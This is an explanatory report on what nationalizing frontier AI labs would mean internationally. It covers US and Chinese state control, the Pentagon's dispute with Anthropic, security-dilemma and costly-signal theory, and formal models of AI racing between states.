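# International consequences of nationalizing frontier AI developers

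## What a state takeover of AI developers would be, and how close any state is

Nationalizing a frontier AI developer means putting a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models under state control. Such companies are also called labs, and the leading ones include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. No state had nationalized one by December 2026, but the idea has become part of ordinary political debate, at least in Washington. Many of the consequences would affect other countries. Rivals would have to decide what the move meant, and allies would be affected because their companies and ministries rent these models over the internet.

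Which models count as "frontier" changes as the best models improve. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes a description of frontier models as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A lab that stops improving its models can therefore lose its frontier status, and a government that seized a frontier lab might no longer own one a year later.

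A state can take over an AI developer in two ways. It can acquire ownership, which in practice means enough voting shares to control the company. It can also leave ownership unchanged and acquire command, which means the final say over what the developer trains, when it releases a model and who may use it. Soft nationalization falls short of both. State control grows through contracts, testing, export rules and procurement, while ownership stays private. The line between soft nationalization and command is a matter of judgement, but if a company can refuse the government's demands and stay in business, it is fair to say the state has not taken it over.

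### Ownership, centralization and secrecy

People usually picture nationalized AI as something like the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs under the US Army. That picture combines three things that a government can choose separately. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes all three but still distinguishes between some of them, treating central management as one demand and government ownership as a further step.

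Government ownership without the other elements of a takeover is already common in the United States. The government took a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, as GMA News reported, and Intel continued to compete with other chipmakers and sell abroad. By June 2026 the government also held shares in mining and quantum computing companies. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), it often got them in exchange for federal money that had originally come without that condition.

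Centralization means merging several developers, or their compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), into one project. This can happen without state involvement, as when Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and the combined unit stayed in the private sector. A government could also press rival labs into a joint project without buying shares in them.

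Military secrecy can cover a technology that the state does not own. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires federal agencies to build a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US military's signals intelligence arm, then decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Because the test is classified, foreign governments cannot see the standard the US applies to these privately owned models.

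The distinction between government ownership and government control matters more abroad than at home. Foreign customers might hardly notice if a government bought 10% of a lab. But a secret military project at the same lab could alarm a rival state and cut off an ally's access within a week, even if the lab stayed fully private.

### Escalation, easier diplomacy, or strain on allies

Three expectations about the international effects compete, and they rest on different parts of the bundle.

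Pessimists expect a takeover to lead to escalation, because a rival cannot easily tell whether a government has seized its labs to make them safer or to win. The result could be a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive step makes another less safe and prompts a countermove. The rival might race to shrink the lead, meaning the time by which the other side's best models are ahead of its own, or it might turn to sabotage. Under one proposed deterrence arrangement, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage it. The risk of escalation depends largely on whether a takeover could work as a costly signal, an action that reveals a state's intent because a state with different intentions would have too much to lose by taking it. Seizing the labs seems unlikely to work as one, since it would help a government that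 wants to slow down as well as one that wants to race. This argument depends mostly on centralization and secrecy, and very little on who owns the labs.

Others expect a takeover to make diplomacy easier. Companies do not sign treaties, and many of the safety commitments labs have publicly made to governments are voluntary and have no legal force. A government that controlled its labs could make promises on their behalf and enforce them. It would also find their conduct harder to disown under the international law rule of attribution, which decides when an act counts as the act of a state. The weak point is verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement. Government control may make verification easier, but secrecy probably makes it harder, so the case for easier diplomacy may depend on the kind of takeover.

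The worry about allies needs no rival at all. A ministry in Tokyo or Berlin that relies on an American model is for now a customer with a contract. If Washington commanded the lab, the same access would become something for governments to bargain over. Open-weight models are the exception: anyone can download their trained parameters and run them, so nobody can later withdraw access. This strain could appear without nationalization in any formal sense, and in June 2026 it briefly did, when the US government used export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. (An export control is a rule requiring government permission to give foreigners an item or technology, and it can apply to foreigners inside the country too.)

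The three are compatible. A takeover could frighten the Chinese government, let the US government make firmer offers in negotiations, and anger the French government at the same time.

### The United States: some say over release, no ownership

So far, the only part of a takeover that the US government has achieved to a meaningful degree is influence over when the most capable models are released and who gets them first. Under the June order, a developer may ask the government whether a model in training counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the two sides may choose those partners together. The 30-day period ends with that limited release rather than the public launch.

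All of this is formally voluntary, and the White House order includes a clause stating that it does not authorize any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Companies joined quickly. By 24 June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models, and the White House was urging Meta to do the same (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

Analysts disagree about how much control the order gives the government. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats it as minimal and overly cautious. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economist, had suggested licensing AI models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and the final text fell far short of that. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, describes the order as involuntary preapproval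 in practice. By then the government had forced Fable off the market and had apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies. The Center for American Progress likewise concluded that the June export controls had left the scheme voluntary in name only.

CSIS makes a stronger case than its critics about the order's text, but the critics are more convincing about the government's conduct. A company that knows the government can shut a model out of the market by other means will think hard before declining an invitation to share it. But the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models at the start of July (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and the order gives officials no say over what a lab trains, which is the decision that would matter most in a race between states.

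Outsiders cannot judge the scheme in much more detail because the government has not published its terms. The White House finalized the framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as one of the unknowns whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which may be the most important question for allies.

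### Talk of equity stakes

State ownership has advanced much less, though it has attracted more attention. On 2 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares rather than cash (Fortune, 2026). The shares would go into a public fund, which his office valued at $7 trillion and estimated could pay every American a yearly dividend of $1,000. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill covers voting shares. It would therefore bring the state close to a takeover, since a holder of half the votes can block almost anything but needs one more vote to take control.

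Within days, Trump took up a milder version, in which companies would donate a small stake. Fortune (2026) reported industry estimates of between 1% and 5%. Speaking to reporters on 5 June, Trump called government stakes in the large AI companies "almost" a partnership with the American public and said the result "would be a beautiful thing", as quoted in Axios' *Trump* (2026). OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund in April, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was privately pitching a government stake to officials well before Sanders made his proposal public.

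In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake. *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who called the conversations very preliminary. The plan would also take equity from other labs, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining. There was still no deal on 1 November, when *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) discussed the idea alongside a new debate over whether Washington should rescue AI companies if the boom collapsed. A rescue would be another way for the government to gain ownership, and a faster one, because a company that needs money has little power to bargain over shares.

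A 5% holding would not by itself give the government control, but it could matter more than its size suggests for two reasons. First, the shares could come with special rights. The US government already holds one "golden share", which lets it veto plant closures and certain other business decisions, and SiliconANGLE found it unclear whether officials would want the same from AI labs. Second, as Axios pointed out, a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit an OpenAI release. Foreign buyers and regulators would notice that too, since an official warning them about a rival's model would represent a shareholder in a competitor.

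### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the sharpest clash so far between a government and an AI lab, the government cut ties with the company rather than taking it over. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department on 27 February 2026 to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Trump and Hegseth also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and forbade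 defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different laws, in separate courts. A court in California set one aside on 27 August. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which keeps Anthropic out of military contracts, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority found "ample support" for the label and one judge dissented. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still pending in November.

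The argument on the Pentagon's side comes close to claiming a right to command AI developers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objected to a supplier of mission-critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses. The government tried to make refusal expensive for Anthropic, but it did not try to run the company or dictate what it trained. Anthropic told the court that the contracts at risk could be worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It refused anyway and remained in business, with its models among the most capable in the world. If the test is who prevails in a disagreement, the United States had not taken over Anthropic, though it had shown every other lab how much business a refusal could put at risk.

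### China: control with few shares

Most of China's leading developers are private or publicly traded companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. The state steers them without full ownership. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could sway public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Communist Party keeps committees inside large firms, and state-backed funds hold golden shares of about 1% in units of ByteDance and Alibaba. Local governments and state funds also supply money and computing power, which they can direct to favoured firms. Full ownership would probably add little to Beijing's control, and it could weaken founders' incentive to take risks and drive away private capital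 and foreign customers, who are already wary of Chinese state firms. A Chinese takeover might therefore never appear in a share register, and foreign observers would have to look for other signs, such as researchers who stop publishing, a lab that stops releasing its model weights, or chips that move from several companies to one site.

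## How a rival government would read a takeover

A takeover of a leading American lab would be hard to hide. Chinese officials would see chips moving, researchers changing employers and perhaps a well-known model disappearing from sale. But most of those signs would look the same whether the US government wanted to prevent an accident or to build a weapon.

### Why a defensive step can frighten a rival

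*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is the classic account of the security dilemma. Jervis pointed out that bars on a house's windows worry only burglars. But Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy strong enough to do that could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies, so German leaders had reason to worry whatever the British intended.

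How badly the dilemma bites depends on two variables. One is whether offence has the advantage, which for Jervis means that destroying an enemy's army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own. This covers both the cost of offsetting each dollar the other side spends on attack and the benefit of striking first. The other variable is whether outsiders can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. If they can, a peaceful state can arm in a way that an aggressor would not. Together the variables give four possible worlds:

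| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races and pressure to strike first | A security dilemma, but states may still be able to feel safe together |
| **Postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable |

It is unclear which column frontier AI belongs in. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people patching it and the people breaking in. The larger dispute is over whether the first state to build much more capable AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way against every other state indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think this may well be impossible, since the leading state would also have to make nuclear retaliation against it tolerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum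 (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that dominance might require models many steps ahead of a rival's. If they are right, AI belongs in the right-hand column for the same reason that Jervis put nuclear weapons there. Neither side can block a nuclear attack, but attacking still makes no sense because the victim can destroy the attacker in return.

Governments act on their beliefs about the balance between offence and defence, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. European leaders before 1914 thought that offence had a large advantage, and they planned for a short war that trenches and machine guns made impossible. A takeover could shift beliefs in the same dangerous direction, even if it didn't improve any models. Chinese leaders who were unsure whether AI would be decisive would see the US government make large sacrifices to control it. They might reasonably conclude that American officials,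 who had seen the best models up close, thought it would be decisive.

A takeover could make a lab's data centres look more threatening to a rival government. Jervis noted that governments pay special attention to steps that a peaceful state would have no reason to take, so a new railway near a border causes more alarm if it has no commercial use. A private lab's data centres have an obvious commercial use, since millions of people pay for what runs on them. If the government merged several labs and stopped selling their best models, that commercial explanation would disappear.

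Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a state project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task, would stand out clearly from civilian AI, which would help states check an agreement not to start one. That may be true, but it does not answer Jervis's question. Building superintelligence carefully and building it for military dominance would require similar chips and many of the same researchers, so a rival could become more certain that a project existed while learning almost nothing about its purpose.

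How much this matters also depends on how vulnerable the rival feels. Jervis argued that states that can survive being cheated can safely wait for better evidence. A Chinese government might wait if its labs were a few months behind, but it would have much less reason to if it thought they were two years behind and losing ground.

### Why an explanation would not be enough

If the US government announced that it had taken over the labs for safety, a rival government could not rely on the statement, because a government with worse intentions would say the same thing.

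In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational states fight at all. Suppose two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting would cost each of them $20. War is then worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon found two main reasons why states might still fail to agree on one.

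States have private information and often gain by misrepresenting it. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". In Fearon's model, a statement does not change the other side's behaviour if the state making it gives up nothing and risks nothing by doing so.

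A costly signal can be more credible, because a bluffer would be unwilling to send it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands, so that breaking a promise later will hurt them, or they can sink costs by spending heavily at the start. A takeover would mostly be a sunk cost. The government would have to compensate shareholders, and it would probably lose some researchers and foreign customers. An administration determined to achieve dominance might accept these losses even more willingly than a cautious one.

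Fearon's second reason is a commitment problem, and it can cause war even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose state A is growing stronger and state B knows it. A's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ today and will be *p*₂ from next year. B values each year's payoff at a fraction *δ* of the year before, and war would cost B an amount *c*. B does better by fighting now if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

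Suppose the disputed stake is worth 1 each year, *δ* is 0.9 and *c* is 2. The whole future stream is worth 10. If B's chance of winning is about to fall from 50% to 30%, fighting now is worth 3 to B, which is half of 10, minus the cost of 2. If B waits, it can get at most the whole stake this year and a tenth of it each year afterwards, because A will need to offer only that much once B is weak. That is worth 1.9, so B attacks. A would gladly promise to offer more later, but nothing would force it to keep the promise.

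*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both mechanisms to the period leading up to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious. A change of ownership alone would not affect the inequality, but pooling several labs' chips might if Chinese leaders thought it would raise *p*₂.

Patell and Guest identify two reasons why promises of restraint would be especially weak in this case. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a state's behaviour while others can still constrain it is weak evidence of how it will behave once they cannot. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change, because officials change their minds or voters replace them. A president who took over the labs to make them safer would eventually hand them to a successor with other plans. Under private ownership, that successor would at least have to overcome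 the companies' resistance first.

### What a takeover would add to government contracts

The Chinese government already knows that the US military wants frontier models. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But a supplier under contract can still refuse, as Anthropic later did over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A full takeover would remove that option, so foreign planners could no longer count on a company's objections to limit the military's use of its models.

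A rival would also wonder why the US government had stopped relying on contracts. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a likely American path from mandatory reporting to conditions on release and then to classified development. It presents outright nationalization as a serious option only if those measures fail or a crisis occurs. If that is roughly right, Chinese analysts would take a sudden takeover as evidence that something had happened, perhaps that a lab had built a model with alarming new abilities. They might be wrong, but the US government would find it hard to prove that without describing its most secret models.

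Secrecy after a takeover would cut off much of what outsiders now learn. Private labs publish papers, advertise new abilities, post prices and take the government to court, and foreign analysts can follow this for free. A rival that lost those sources would rely more on spies and worst-case guesses.

### Three kinds of takeover, three different readings

A minority shareholding would probably cause little alarm. If the US government bought 5% of OpenAI, the company would keep selling the same models from the same data centres, and Chinese officials could see the purchase as industrial policy, like the Intel stake. Special voting rights might cause more alarm, especially if they let the government block foreign sales. Even then, the main effect would be on customers, and a rival's military would learn little from the arrangement.

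At the other extreme, a merged project under military command would concentrate chips in fewer places, remove the commercial explanation for them, and put people in charge whose job is to win wars. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would rationally see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence. They allow that a rival might not see it this way if it didn't grasp what superintelligence could do, believed it could still win, or didn't know about the project, though they think secrecy is unlikely at the necessary scale. Nobody has shown that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, but a Chinese planner would not need to be certain of it to start preparing.

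A civilian safety agency with authority over the labs should be the least threatening form of full control, because it could publish its standards and have a legal mandate to stop dangerous training runs. But the word "civilian" would not reassure anyone who knew the nuclear precedent. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Manhattan Project in 1947, was a civilian agency, and it produced the American nuclear arsenal. An AI agency's models and staff could move to military work just as easily, perhaps by a single classified order. Limits that an aggressive government would hate, such as a legal ban on weapons work or a published cap on the agency's computing power, would make it credible.

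### The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project

American officials have not always been careful to sound defensive. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that the first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. The proposal was milder than its name suggested. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and top priority for the project in defence supply orders, but it did not ask the government to buy the labs.

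The recommendation was a weak signal, because the Commission could not spend any of the money itself. Katzke and Futerman, writing a month later, thought it had not yet had much influence on US military or industrial policy. But its stated purpose was to win. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), which introduced an interview with two of the commissioners, described a broad bipartisan wish to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI. If a later administration took over the labs and said it was doing so for safety, Chinese officials would have to disregard this history to believe it.

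The proposal also assumed that the rival was racing to build AGI, which may not have been true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment showed that China was in such a race. They think an American race could persuade the Chinese government that it had to race too.

Chinese leaders have publicly called for cooperation on AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organization for AI cooperation. Li was not responding to the Commission. The speech is also weak evidence of what the Chinese government privately believed, because a state that was behind in AI would have good reason to call for sharing it, regardless of its plans.

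### Do Chinese officials already see the labs as part of the state?

A rival government would learn little from a takeover if it already expects American labs to obey their government. A planner who puts the chance that a lab will obey at 90%, for example, could raise that estimate by at most ten points.

Some evidence supports this view. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between the company's abilities and American state power, according to a 2025 study by Xiao that Patell and Guest quote. The researchers drew these connections even though DeepMind was based in London and had built a program to play a board game.

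In early June 2026, reports suggested that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic had also placed engineers inside the agency. The NSA is part of the department that had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk a few months earlier. Although an American reader might see a company standing up to the military, a Chinese reader could reasonably think the dispute had changed very little.

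The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts took the dispute and the engineers at the NSA as proof that the US government will not let a company's values override national security once AI becomes strategically central. The article expects the Chinese government to read the June restrictions on Fable 5 as a sign of how closely the labs are tied to intelligence agencies, and to give little weight to the safety argument. It also lists older grounds for suspicion, including a former NSA director's seat on OpenAI's board and lab leaders' habit of comparing AI to nuclear weapons. This evidence is useful but secondhand. The article does not name the analysts, and what they write may differ from what China's leaders believe.

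Americans view China in much the same way. A Cairo Review article finds that US analysts often regard Chinese labs as already effectively nationalized. In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. The Cairo Review article says there is no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, which is hard to reconcile with the official's claim. Part of the problem is that outsiders cannot easily settle the matter.

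The counterargument seems largely right about ownership. Officials on both sides already discount the word "private", so a share purchase would mostly confirm what they think. The counterargument is much less convincing about centralization and secrecy. Believing that OpenAI would obey a government order is different from believing that the government has issued one and put several labs' chips to work on one secret project. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited the movement of researchers between labs and countries, and the many open-weight models, as signs that no real race had begun. If those signs disappeared together, even a Chinese analyst who already assumed the labs would obey Washington would have new evidence of a race.

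### What reassurance could change

A promise of peaceful intent would help only if breaking it brought a heavy penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it. The penalty would also have to outweigh whatever an aggressive government hoped to gain, which at the extreme is dominance over every other state.

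Advance notice is more modest and probably more achievable. The US government could tell the Chinese government about a takeover before announcing it, and later warn it of unusually large training runs. A channel for this may already exist. Axios reported that in September 2026 the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a line for reporting AI incidents. Notice would remove surprise, although it would not prove good intentions. Jervis regarded strategies that depend on surprise as almost always offensive.

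Foreign observers inside the project would be far more convincing, because a government with something to hide would not want them there, but they would also be a serious security risk. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders refused to compromise because they underestimated the Japanese army, and the Japanese could not correct them without revealing how they planned to fight. Similarly, an American official who showed a visitor exactly what a model could not do might also show how to defeat it.

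Some measures avoid the worst of this. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes "installment costs", which a government incurs repeatedly over time, such as continuing verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres. An observer can count chips without seeing a model's weights. Installment costs also suit the type shift problem better than a single gesture, because the rival would at least get a warning if a new president expelled the inspectors.

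The rising state could best reassure its rival by limiting its own strength. Fearon points out that this can be in the rising state's interest if it prevents an attack. For a nationalized American lab, it might mean capping its computing power or continuing to sell its best models abroad. A government that had just paid for a takeover would find such limits hard to accept.

The United States may not need a rival's complete trust to reassure it. Patell and Guest note that a rival is likely to be unsure whether AI can give anyone decisive power, whether the United States is about to get that power, and whether it would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Reassurance only has to keep the combined fear below the point at which the rival would act, and only until the rival catches up or the strategic situation changes in some other way.

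### If China moved first

According to the Cairo Review, the Chinese government would consider tougher measures if a crucial lab resisted its guidance, if a crisis broke out over Taiwan or if a model caused a serious incident. Even then, it would probably start with tighter licensing, control over who gets computing power and direct instructions to managers. American analysts, many of whom already assume the worst, would have to guess what had happened.

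The clearest signal might come if Chinese labs stopped releasing open-weight models, which win them users and goodwill abroad. If several labs stopped at once, US officials could conclude that the models now had a use worth more than foreign customers. There could also be a more ordinary explanation, such as the labs wanting to charge for their models.

The Cairo Review lists a Chinese breakthrough, or evidence that China had integrated frontier models into its military in a way that threatened the US advantage, among the shocks that could push the United States towards nationalization. Perhaps the most important condition it lists for Chinese nationalization is evidence that American or allied labs have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's. A takeover in either country could look like such evidence to the other government,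 and so give it a reason to nationalize too.

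## Whether a takeover would speed up or slow down the race between states

A race between states can get worse if they build more capable models sooner or give up more safety to stay ahead. A takeover might worsen the first problem and ease the second, since a merged American project could move faster and still be more careful if its leaders felt sure of winning. Most formal work concentrates on safety.

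### A basic model of racing

Much of that work builds on a model of the race to build the first powerful AI from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

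A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, it receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* sets how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. When *μ* is large, teams differ so much in ability that taking more risk rarely changes who wins, but when it is small, a little more risk can be enough to win.

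In the model's three versions, teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

The version without any information is the easiest to solve. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. Against this gain of *εse*/*μ*, it runs an extra disaster risk of *ε* whenever it wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore

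1 − *μ*/(*en*)

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Enmity and the number of teams enter only as a product, so halving one does exactly as much good as halving the other.

In all three versions, risk falls when capability matters more and when enmity is lower. Having fewer teams usually lowers risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is large. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, for example, the risk is about 0.5% with five teams and 2% with two.

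Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because teams that know they are weak or close behind have more reason to take risks.

### Fewer teams but more enmity

A takeover that merged the American labs would reduce *n*, but might also raise *e*. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the two effects trade off.

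Suppose that four American labs and one Chinese lab are racing, with *μ* = 1. Enmity is 0.1 between any two American labs, since each hardly minds if the other wins, and 0.6 between an American lab and the Chinese lab. The model allows only one level of enmity, but the average over all ten pairs, 0.3, can serve as a rough substitute.

The US government now merges its four labs, leaving two teams. Enmity between them is 0.6 even if nobody has become more hostile, because the friendlier rivalries have disappeared. If the takeover also alarms the Chinese government, enmity might reach 0.9. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

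| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: five teams, enmity 0.3** | 33% | 62% | 51% |
| **After: two teams, enmity 0.6** | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| **After: two teams, enmity 0.9** | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| **Enmity at which the merger makes no difference** | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The merger lowers the risk if enmity rises to 0.6 but increases it if enmity rises to 0.9. In the first column, the merger lowers the risk as long as enmity rises by a factor of less than 2.5, because the number of teams fell by that factor.

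Secrecy could reverse the result. If everyone knew everyone's capability before the merger and each side knew only its own afterwards, the risk would rise from 51% to 58% even at the lower level of enmity.

This calculation does not depend on whether the government owns the labs. A private company that bought the other three would reduce the number of teams just as much, though it would probably alarm China less.

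The example also leaves out the main attraction of a merger, which is that pooled chips might make the merged team stronger. The version in which everyone knows everything gives some idea of how much that could matter, because the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team and *e* is enmity. If enmity is 0.6, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the leader's safety level from one-half to 1. If the merger also raised enmity to 0.9, the safety level would reach only two-thirds.

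### What a longer lead might buy

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this trade-off less formally in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They treat the size of the US lead over China as the main influence on how hard the US races. A project that expects to finish a year ahead can spend several months on safety work and still come first, which a lead of a few weeks would not allow. They think the most valuable time to slow down would be between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. Speeding up now could reduce racing later if the US used the extra lead to slow down during that period.

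Pooling the compute of several labs could lengthen a country's lead, but a single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer competing teams might produce fewer new ideas. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide because it put large sums into a field that had received very little, whereas private investors already fund frontier AI heavily.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model in which merging firms slows development and lowers the risk of catastrophe. Firms in the model divide their resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. The model concerns how much of their resources developers choose to put into speed, while the case for pooling depends on how much progress a given amount of compute can produce. Both effects could be real,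 so a merged project might waste less compute and still choose to move more slowly.

A faster American project would not necessarily gain a longer lead. The Chinese government might merge its own labs in response, and Forethought acknowledges that it might do so more quickly and efficiently. A nominal lead of a year might also be worth very little if China could steal the model's weights. One project would probably be harder to steal from than several, but it would also be a more tempting target. China could also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

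The hardest obstacle to a pause may be political. A government that took over its labs to beat China would find it awkward to announce a pause a year later, even with its longest lead ever. Officials who had promised victory might refuse to use that lead to slow down.

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought conclude that the net effect on US–China racing is unclear. Their rough best guess is that racing would intensify, because China would speed up and try harder to steal model weights. They say they could be wrong if China lacked the compute to keep up, or if the United States centralized with surprising efficiency.

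The domestic benefit of merging labs may also be smaller than the drop in the number of teams suggests. Teams inside a single project can compete with one another, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition can even encourage safety, for example when labs check each other's models or publish safety research to look more responsible. Good regulation is difficult, though, and without a merger, government rules might do very little to slow American labs, according to the note.

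Their guess seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on how much faster China could go. If the Chinese government was already giving its best labs all the compute it could find, alarm would not produce more chips. Centralization would then widen the American lead without speeding China up much. If Chinese labs were holding back for commercial reasons, an American merger could remove those reasons within months.

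### How the country behind would respond

A longer lead may make the leader more careful but its rival more reckless. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, summarize the earlier result as showing that a larger gap lowers risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A takeover that lengthened the lead and frightened the rival could produce a large gap and high hostility together, which would raise the risk.

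The same pattern appears in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which examines when stopping the development of superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a win by a state that raced carries a 15% chance of catastrophe for both, while a win by a state that paused carries none. The model expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

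In one of their settings, the winner gets everything and luck plays a small part. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and the two states are level, their formulas allow two stable outcomes, one in which both states pause and one in which both race because neither trusts the other.

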